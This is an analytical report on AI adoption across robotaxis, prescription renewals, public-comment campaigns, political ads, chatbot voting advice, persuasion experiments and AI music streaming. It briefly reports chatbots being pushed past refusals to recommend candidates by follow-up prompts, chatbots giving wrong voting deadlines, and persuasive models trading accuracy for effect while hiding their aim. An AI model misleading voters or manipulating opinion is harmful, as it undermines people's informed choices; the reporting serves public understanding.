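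Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. The project, now a separate company called Waymo, started charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, but at first it usually kept an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, about eleven years after testing began.

Technology must account for most of that time, because Arizona required few permits. The effect of permits is clearer in California, where Waymo was already giving driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 but couldn't charge the public for them until the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved this in August 2023. The delay was a year or so, compared with more than a decade of engineering.

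Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By October it had over 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 American markets and had driven 270 million miles in commercial service, according to *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of one year's driving.

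Counting miles also overstates how much service people get. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger.

### Cars, depots and permission to use the freeway

Waymo now has permission to operate in many cities where it has few cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that in September the company had more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 50 in Houston and a few dozen in Denver. Some of these services were new, and Waymo may be choosing to expand cautiously.

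Each car needs somewhere to park, charge and be cleaned. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft provides these services for a fee and opened an 80,000-square-foot depot in October. Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* reports that Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous, still expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale, citing hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI.

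Driverless taxis are getting cheaper. Waymo's newest model costs less to deploy than its predecessor, and Tesla sells its two-seat Cybercab for $29,990, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Waymo's figures imply about 18 rides per vehicle a day. At that rate, a $29,990 car that lasted five years would cost about 90 cents per ride, before charging, cleaning, repairs and insurance. That is roughly 900 times the estimated cost of sending a bot to a web page, so a taxi company can't add trips as cheaply as a crawler's operator can add page visits.

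Tesla's experience in Texas, where the rules are fairly relaxed, shows that a permit can be weak evidence of actual use. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that the number of Tesla taxis on the state's register rose from 42 in late May to 1,302 on November 10, five more than Waymo had. But the register counts all vehicles that are allowed to operate, whether or not they carry passengers. By the end of September, Tesla's taxis had driven only about 2 million miles without supervision, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). In California, Tesla's taxis still carry a safety driver.

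Robotaxis may still drive only where their permits allow. On December 3 the California Public Utilities Commission voted to allow airport trips under all four of its permit programs, but each airport must also agree, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). On November 5, three Waymo cars had entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The state's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from freeways, and the company paused paid freeway rides in all its markets, according to the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

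This restriction is a permit delay with a technological cause. It came within two weeks of the November incidents, much faster than the correction of Robodebt, although the department knew of a similar incident in May. Anyone can see a car in a construction zone, and the department could stop all of Waymo's freeway driving at once without waiting for injured people to sue.

### Safety on the road

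Crashes involving Waymo taxis tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, but the fleet also grew. Waymo says its crashes per million miles have fallen each year since 2023. About 80% of reported Waymo crashes in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injuries, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

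These figures don't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's own researchers did so in 2025, and estimated from 56.7 million driverless miles that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people driving in the same cities. The company has an interest in the result, but the difference is large. Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had crashes causing about three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles.

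If the cars are this much safer, each year of delay means more road deaths, and a rule that protects taxi drivers' jobs by delaying the cars also puts people on the road at greater risk. There is no comparable evidence yet for prescriptions.

### Bottlenecks and the last 20%

A bottleneck limits how much software can speed up a whole process. If software does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1−p)+p/s) times faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours and software makes eight of them instant. The job still takes two hours, so it is five times faster, and improving the software's part can't make it any faster.

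The speedup is much larger if software also takes over the last 20%. If it did half of those two hours of work instantly, the whole job would go ten times faster than originally. If it did the entire last 20% ten times faster, the job would take 12 minutes instead of ten hours, which is 50 times faster. If that part became instant too, the formula would set no limit on the speedup.

Doctronic's software refers 28% of renewal requests to a doctor. As a rough estimate, assume that a doctor needs five minutes for an ordinary renewal or a referred case, and one minute to check a renewal the software recommends. Doctors in the first phase can then handle about 2.4 times as many requests as before. Checking only 10% of the recommended renewals raises this to 3.4. Ending the checks would raise it only to 3.6, because referrals would still take as long. Halving referrals while still checking 10%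 would raise it to 6.4. The company would therefore gain more from reducing referrals than from removing the last checks. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz says it can tune the system to approve more cases.

Doctors considered 69% of the referrals justified, so halving them would mean approving some cases that a doctor ought to see, unless the software improved.

Driving is limited instead by travel time, and a driverless taxi crosses the city no faster than one with a driver. Automation removes the driver's labor, but people still clean and repair the cars.

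### How long the barriers last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI can spread only as fast as people, organizations and institutions can change, and that safety requirements slow it further. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators still have no agreed standard for such tools. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek's health summit that nobody knows whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm.

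The eleven years Waymo took to launch a public driverless service support their view, as do the ten months Doctronic has spent in a phase covering 250 patients. But a slow start doesn't guarantee slow growth. Waymo's paid rides increased tenfold in about two years, and Utah moved from renewals to first-time prescriptions within nine months. Better AI should shorten the engineering. Competition between states can shorten the wait for permission, because a state that wants investment can offer looser rules than its neighbors, and companies may avoid small states that insist on their own rules. If Utah's results are good, other states can also use them instead of starting their own tests from scratch.

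Some delays are hard to shorten in this way. Even with AI, it takes a year to find out whether patients are healthier after a year, and a depot needs land and an electricity supply. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about the first years of adoption in a risky field, but their argument is less convincing about how long the slow period lasts.

Most of these barriers seem to delay decoupling rather than prevent it. Utah requires doctors to review every case until the software meets a set standard, and only a sample after that, so better software removes most of the requirement. Depots and cars take money and time, but companies are already building them. California's ban on independent clinical AI, however, applies no matter how well the software performs. It could last as long as voters support it, though their support may weaken if people in neighboring states can renew a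 prescription at any hour for $4.

A human may have little to do even where the law still requires one. In the final phase of Utah's agreement, a prescription renewal can carry the name of a clinician who has not spoken to the patient or looked at the case.

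## Politics: machine-written comments, campaign ads and the tax base

Every ballot in an election has to come from a different eligible person, whereas one clinician can put her name on thousands of prescriptions. Besides votes, governments ask people for opinions on proposed rules, and they need taxes, soldiers, police officers and clerks. Software can already write opinions for almost nothing, but it can't lawfully vote. It's mostly too early to tell whether it could also replace taxpayers and public servants, though the history of oil-rich countries offers some evidence.

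### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered two rules to favor electric heaters over gas ones. Companies that make, distribute or install gas heaters would have paid a fee on each new one, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

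Before it rejected proposed pollution rules, Southern California's air board received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. An agenda item usually attracts five comments or fewer. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls AI-powered advocacy software. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign but hasn't said who paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

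It isn't clear what AI contributed. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing individual letters, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI did not write the letters in this campaign. He had said earlier that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is plausible when someone else has drafted the letter.

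The more serious doubt is whether the named senders agreed to send anything. The agency's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Clevinger suggested that people might have forgotten.

Even if those five were a random sample, three denials would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails (roughly 3,000 to 19,000) being unauthorized. They probably weren't a random sample, because people choose whether to reply. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) correctly reports that a majority of respondents denied sending comments, but that majority was three people. It also describes a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 10 residents said messages sent in their names were forged.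 That is firmer evidence of false names, although the campaign sent only dozens of comments.

Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the Southern California vote. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them, so a small influence could have been enough. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and an appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Klink adds that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Nobody outside the board can tell how its members would have voted without the emails.

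In February 2026 advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general* (2026). Supporters were still asking for an inquiry in April, and neither office appears to have announced one.

### Arguments and head counts

A public comment gives officials an argument and shows that somebody cared enough to send it. Software can supply the argument, sometimes a good one, but the number of comments is meaningful only if a person is behind each one. Like cover letters on freelance sites, comments become weaker evidence when they take no effort to write.

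A British consultation on vaping shows how far false responses can distort a count. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, cites press reports of a University of Edinburgh study. The government received 118,756 responses in 2023 and judged 76% of them fraudulent. Of the rest, 79.6%, or about 22,700 people, supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response and all the fraudulent ones had opposed the restrictions, support would have appeared to be 19%.

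The department caught these responses and excluded them. Doing so will probably be harder in future, because the bots mostly targeted multiple-choice questions, whereas an AI model can write 90,000 letters that all differ.

Some agencies have made it a little harder to contact them. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) describes an Irish office that now takes appeals only by post or through a web form, after receiving long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant references. Officials hoped the form's word limit would help, though one pointed out that people could paste AI text into it. The office's €50 fee is a stronger barrier, since 20,000 appeals would cost €1 million. But the fee also keeps out people who can't afford it, and staff worried that a compulsory web form would exclude people who aren't comfortable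 with computers.

Checking a random sample of senders would exclude fewer people. If a regulator reached 200 randomly chosen senders and 60% denied writing their comments, it could estimate the share among all senders at between about 53% and 67%. Getting senders to answer is difficult, as the air district found.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The growth looks so large because the 2024 total was only about $50,000. The 2026 spending was less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact projected in 2025 for political advertising over the whole election cycle.

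The figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, and it measures what sponsors paid to show the ads. AI replaced some of the actors and film crews who would have made the ads, but people still paid for them, watched them and voted.

The count is certainly too low, because researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having staff look for suspicious images, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). A deepfake, a realistic video of someone doing something they never did, is more likely to make the news than a slightly improved background. Republican candidates and their supporters accounted for more than 90% of the $187 million, but part of the gap between the parties might exist because some uses of AI are easier to spot than others.

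In September, 69% of the identified ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, carried no AI disclaimer. The true share without one is probably higher, because ads with disclaimers were easier to find. State laws seem to have made little difference. More than 30 states regulate AI-generated media in political ads. Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* reports that 29% of the AI ads from those states disclosed their use of AI, compared with 32% elsewhere. Some of these laws cover only deepfakes of candidates, and some took effect after the ads ran, so the comparison doesn't show how many campaigns broke the law. Disclaimers can also be easy to miss. In one Texas ad, the disclaimer appeared for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

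Many of the candidates supported by AI ads lost. Strategists interviewed for NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the ads hadn't been decisive, partly because many were absurd. This is weak evidence for or against the ads' effectiveness, because Republicans had a bad election generally and candidates who are already behind may be more willing to try a cheap, provocative ad. Measuring the effect would require randomly assigning voters to see either AI ads or ordinary ads.

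### Asking a chatbot about the ballot

Voters also turned to AI for help. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. In a survey cited in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?*, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary, whether or not they wanted one. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

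NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven AI services, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or a required step. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan later than the real ones.

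Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If every service answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary web version gave similar results.

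NPR also tried to get five chatbots to recommend candidates. All refused at first, but after two or three prompts, including one claiming the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list that matched the user's stated views. Critics think chatbots should never do this, but a voter who knows nothing about the candidates for comptroller might reasonably disagree if the list is accurate.

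Voting advice from chatbots can be inaccurate, though. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes a test during Hungary's 2026 election in which 96% of responses from ChatGPT and Gemini included a party that wasn't on the ballot. When given a detailed profile of a supporter of the opposition party Tisza, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of tests. The researchers found no sign that this was deliberate, and the party's rapid rise after 2024 may explain some of it. But such a mistake would push many voters in the same direction, much as one update to a shopping agent can change thousands of purchases.

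Candidates have begun writing for chatbots, much as sellers rewrite product descriptions for shopping agents. Chatbots said little about a Missouri candidate's priorities but began describing them after he published a question-and-answer page on his website. Supplying missing information this way is harmless, but an opponent could use the same method to spread an invented scandal.

### How much a conversation changes a voter's mind

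The largest experiments on persuasion measured what happens when a chatbot tries to change someone's opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 AI models argue with them about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

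The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they gave many facts. Telling them to focus on information raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, whereas tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. One Republican strategist told NPR that the next AI ads will target individuals based on their online behavior and will be more effective. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that targeting will make ads more effective, although it tested conversations rather than ads.

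When models were more persuasive, they were usually less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may not have persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Opinions about candidates moved less. For *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. The first effect was roughly four times that of traditional ads tested in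 2016 and 2020, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. About a third of the change remained weeks later. Models also moved voters in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

The 3.9-point shift measures movement on the preference scale, not the share of voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers Trump. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters use the chatbot. Suppose a million people vote in a state and 10,000 of them talk to a campaign's chatbot. If 4% of those 10,000 changed their vote, which the experiment doesn't establish, the campaign would win over 400 people. If only a third of the changes lasted, it would win over about 130. Numbers that small could decide a very close race, but few others.

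Newer experiments address some of these gaps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests four chatbots against videos of human advocates, which is closer to the choice a campaign faces. The videos last 30 to 60 seconds, but the chats can last more than eight minutes, so any advantage for the chatbots could come partly from the extra time. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures behavior, such as signing real British petitions, and concludes that AI can influence it, though signing a petition takes much less effort than voting. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, whereas participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew about the persuasion attempt.

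All these studies recruited their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political argument with a campaign's chatbot. But people do have long conversations with assistants they already use, as the man in West Virginia did. If the companies that run those assistants ever wanted to persuade voters, they could therefore reach far more of them than a campaign could.

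### Why software can't cast a vote

An agent can research a ballot, argue for a candidate and print a list for a voter to take to the polling station, but in the United States only adult citizens can vote in federal elections. Nearly every state keeps a register of eligible people and accepts one ballot from each. Britain lets a voter appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be a person who is eligible to vote. A blind voter may use software to help read a ballot, but the vote still counts as her own.

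Voter registration limits how far automation can multiply votes. A consultant who wants to generate 20,000 emails needs people's names and addresses, but may be able to use them without those people knowing. To get 20,000 votes, he has to persuade 20,000 registered voters or commit fraud on a scale that would be very hard to hide.

The law protects the act of voting but not the thinking that comes before it. A voter who copies a chatbot's list without reading it is much like an official who signs whatever the software recommends. But the ballot is secret, so unlike the official, she can ignore the list without anyone knowing.

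### Whether states serve people because they need them

In 1640 Charles I of England recalled Parliament after ruling without it for eleven years, because he needed money to fight the Scots. Rulers who depend on taxes often have to bargain with the people who pay them. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In 1986, soldiers in the Philippines refused to fire on crowds protesting against Ferdinand Marcos, and he lost power within days.

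Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence. They argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on company profits. If a strike stops a tenth of all paid work for a year, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If taxes on wages supplied only 10% of the revenue, the same strike would cost it 1%.

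Oil provides a partial test, because a government that sells oil can raise a lot of money without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that such governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he estimated that oil states were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

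Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and Saudi Arabia might have remained a monarchy without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

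Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the relationship between oil and democracy had changed. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and began to receive the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Ross and Andersen found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980, although it may have had no such effect earlier.

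This reply is fairly convincing, since the theory is about money that reaches the government rather than oil itself. But the finding mostly concerns whether autocracies become democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence therefore gives more support to the worry that people without political rights won't gain them than to the prediction that people who have them will lose them.

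Oil is a poor comparison in other respects. It may understate the danger, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. Its history can't show what would happen if software did their work too. But oil comes from one industry that a government can seize, while AI profits might come from many companies, or go mostly to companies in other countries. A government without a large AI industry might lose its tax base without gaining another.

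The Gulf states also complicate the claim that governments serve the people they need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work but have few political rights and can lose their residence permits. Citizens are a small minority whose taxes the state hardly needs, yet they receive generous public services. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the rulers still need citizens' loyalty, and that receiving generous services isn't the same as having influence. Both points seem right, but neither explains why the foreign workers, whose labor these states depend on, have so few rights.

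Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents could vote the governor out and campaign for a larger dividend without his permission. People who relied entirely on such payments would need to keep that political power after losing their economic power.

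Meanwhile, companies may gain influence. The Standard reports that Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million opposing a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of spending, although industries have long done it and it doesn't always work.

### How politics differs from the web

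Political feedback is slow. Americans elect their House of Representatives only every two years, and elections did little to stop the faulty welfare systems described earlier. Eight months passed between the air board's vote and the newspaper report that questioned the emails. Political mistakes can also be harder to undo than a bad purchase. Someone who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot may be unable to vote in that election.

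Identity checks vary as much within politics as between politics and the web. Submitting a public comment may require no more proof of identity than posting a product review, so officials who count comments face much the same problem as a website that counts visits. Voting requires more proof than almost anything people do online. Evidence from the web is therefore a reasonable guide to how AI agents affect comments and campaign messages, but a poor guide to how they affect the number of votes.

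The largest difference is that leaving a country is much harder than leaving a website, though some companies can move more easily than people. If one AI company paid a third of a small country's taxes, its threat to report its profits elsewhere could worry the government more than thousands of families threatening to emigrate.

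## Culture: AI-made music on streaming services

Music streaming resembles the web more closely than voting does. Listeners can skip a song they dislike in a second, anyone can upload one without a licence, and AI services can generate one for a few cents. However, most of streaming's income comes from subscriptions rather than advertising.

### Why ideas have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs and habits as well as art and media. They compare its development to evolution, because ideas and works survive when people copy them. All of them have needed human hosts to remember them and pass them on. A good recipe or a fair way of settling quarrels tends to spread because it helps the communities that adopt it. A practice that badly weakens its hosts tends to disappear along with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members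 in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

This dependence only loosely limits harm. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and still spread, because it usually kills people decades after they start, when their children may be smoking too. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection is imperfect, and claim only that it has made the most destructive ideas unlikely to last. They argue that if software could write, recommend and repeat an ideology by itself, the ideology could keep spreading even while it ruined its believers.

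Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its replies, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. Some models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading, presumably because they found Sydney entertaining.

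Automating production alone wouldn't remove the protection. Somebody or something also has to select a song from millions of others and enjoy it. Streaming services have long used software to help select songs, but it learns largely from what people skip, save and replay. As long as that continues, human taste will strongly influence which songs survive, even if AI makes most of them.

### What arrives and what people play

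The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. Writing for the company, Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. That is up from about 30,000 in September 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, but the number has hardly changed since June.

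AI-made tracks have mostly added to other music uploads instead of replacing them. Deezer (2025) counted just over 50,000 AI tracks a day in autumn 2025, or 34% of uploads, which implies about 97,000 other tracks a day. In April 2026, Deezer counted 75,000 a day, or 44%, which implies about 95,000 others. Some of those other tracks were probably made partly with AI.

Deezer's detector looks for artifacts, which are traces an AI model leaves in the sound that people usually can't hear. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At that rate, about 180 AI tracks would go undetected each day. The real number could be higher. In a report described by Michigan Public (2025), the company's researchers acknowledged that the tool could detect songs only from certain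 generators, though Deezer says it has since become better at detecting songs from unfamiliar ones. Deezer labels whole albums rather than single tracks to reduce errors.

Fully AI-made tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody manipulated the count, typically with automated accounts. If 85% are fake, real people listening to AI tracks account for about two to five of every 1,000 streams on the service. This estimate combines figures from different years and uses the highest rate of fraud, so real listening could be greater.

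Deezer also reports that 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent, or 80 in every 1,000. AI tracks could account for at most 26 of those 80, about a third, so most streaming fraud seems to use other music.

### Whether listeners are rejecting AI music

The 50% is a share of new tracks, while the 1% to 3% is a share of all listening, most of which goes to music that was already in the catalogue. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why so few people play them. The figures are therefore not good evidence that people have heard AI music and don't want it.

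Figures from Tidal, a smaller service, avoid the first problem. IBTimes UK's *Tidal To Block up to 85,000 Songs Daily* (2026) reports that 27 million of Tidal's tracks, or 6.3% of the catalogue, carry an AI label, and that 96% of these had no streams in the previous three months, which leaves about a million that did. Many human tracks also go unheard. The data company Luminate found that about a quarter of the tracks it followed had no streams in 2023. Interpreting the 96% would require knowing the share of human tracks on Tidal that had no streams in the same three months.

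According to Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026), Spotify removed 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations this year and found a clear pattern of listeners rejecting them. That finding is partly circular, because Spotify lists listener engagement among the signals it uses to identify slop, in a statement quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). An AI song that people enjoyed was therefore less likely to be classed as slop.

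Searches may be better evidence, because typing an artist's name is a deliberate choice. Qazinform's *Spotify removes 50 million AI spam tracks* (2026) reports that about 300,000 artists with Spotify's verification badge, which is meant to highlight human artists, make up more than 99% of the artists people search for. But people mostly search for names they already know, and artists Spotify doesn't recommend are less likely to become known.

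Many people may hear AI music without realizing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% had at least one such track, up from the 43% that Deezer (2026) reported in June. The survey and the count cover different people, so we can't tell from them how many of the 74% were wrong. Even a small share of AI music could also produce the 57% figure. If each person had 500 songs, with AI tracks scattered among them at random, AI would need to have made only 1 song in 600.

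People also have trouble recognizing AI music by ear. In the 2025 edition of the survey, 97% of 9,000 people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. The result depends heavily on which three songs the researchers picked, but it suggests that people don't avoid AI music because of its sound alone. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* that people replay AI songs they like, as they would any other song, but feel much less attached to the artists. If he is right, listeners partly value the musician, and AI may have more trouble replacing musicians whose fans follow their lives and go to their concerts than those who make background music.

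### How fake streams take money from musicians

Streaming services typically put a share of their income into a royalty pool and divide it roughly in proportion to streams. If the pool is $1,000,000 and there are one billion real streams, each stream earns $0.001, so a band with a million streams receives $1,000.

A fraudster now adds 20 million fake streams. The pool doesn't grow, so each stream earns about $0.00098. The band receives about $980 and the fraudster about $19,600. Subscribers are unlikely to notice, because they pay the same fee and hear the same music.

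AI helps the fraudster by supplying songs. Twenty million plays of one unknown song would attract attention, but the same number spread across 10,000 songs, at 2,000 plays each, might not. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs this way, according to a 2024 US indictment. Prosecutors cited a 2017 calculation in which 1,040 automated accounts each played about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, those 661,440 streams would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

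A scheme like this is an unusually complete case of decoupling, since software makes the songs and plays them, and nobody needs to enjoy them. But it still depends on money from human subscribers, who listen to something else.

Services can undo the damage by leaving fake streams out of the calculation, as Deezer does when it detects them. If it caught 18 million of the 20 million fake streams, the fraudster would receive only about $2,000. Spotify makes fraud harder by paying nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year, so a fraudster can't spread plays across too many tracks. Such tracks had earned an average of $3 a year, according to Engadget's *Spotify confirms it won't offer payouts for songs with fewer than 1,000 plays*.

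Spotify says that tracks with strong signs of AI are ten times more likely than others to fall below this threshold. If that compares probabilities across all tracks, at most 10% of other tracks can fall below it, since the share of AI tracks can't exceed 100%. But Luminate found that 86% of all tracks had 1,000 streams or fewer in 2023. Spotify may be comparing odds, or counting only some of its catalogue. In either case, the difference between AI and human tracks could be much smaller than "ten times" suggests.

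Stopping fraud doesn't help musicians who lose real listeners to AI songs. If people chose AI songs for a fifth of their listening, $200,000 of the example pool would go to whoever uploaded those songs. Nothing on that scale has happened yet. Engadget cites an estimate that the ten most popular AI artists on Spotify had earned about $2.4 million by July 2026. Even if they had earned it all in one year, that would be roughly 0.02% of the $10 billion or so that Spotify paid out in royalties in 2024.

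### Labels, hidden tracks and a ban

Deezer labels AI tracks and doesn't recommend them, but it pays for real streams of them. Lanternier argues that if people want to listen to a song, it has value and somebody should be paid for it. Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of the year. In the survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter it out.

Spotify's AI label applies to artists rather than recordings. Since September, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose identities are AI-generated and has left their music out of personal recommendations by default, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotify to label ‘AI personas’ and exclude AI music from personal recommendations* (2026). A real person who uploads AI-made songs under her own name could presumably avoid the badge, although Spotify also lets artists disclose AI use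 in a song's credits.

Tidal has gone furthest of the three. In June it stopped paying royalties for fully AI-made music but still accepted it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Such music still made up 43% of new tracks over the 90 days before Tidal's latest announcement. From December 9 Tidal will reject fully AI-made tracks and begin deleting the about 29 million it already has. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, already has a ban, according to Engadget's *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (2026).

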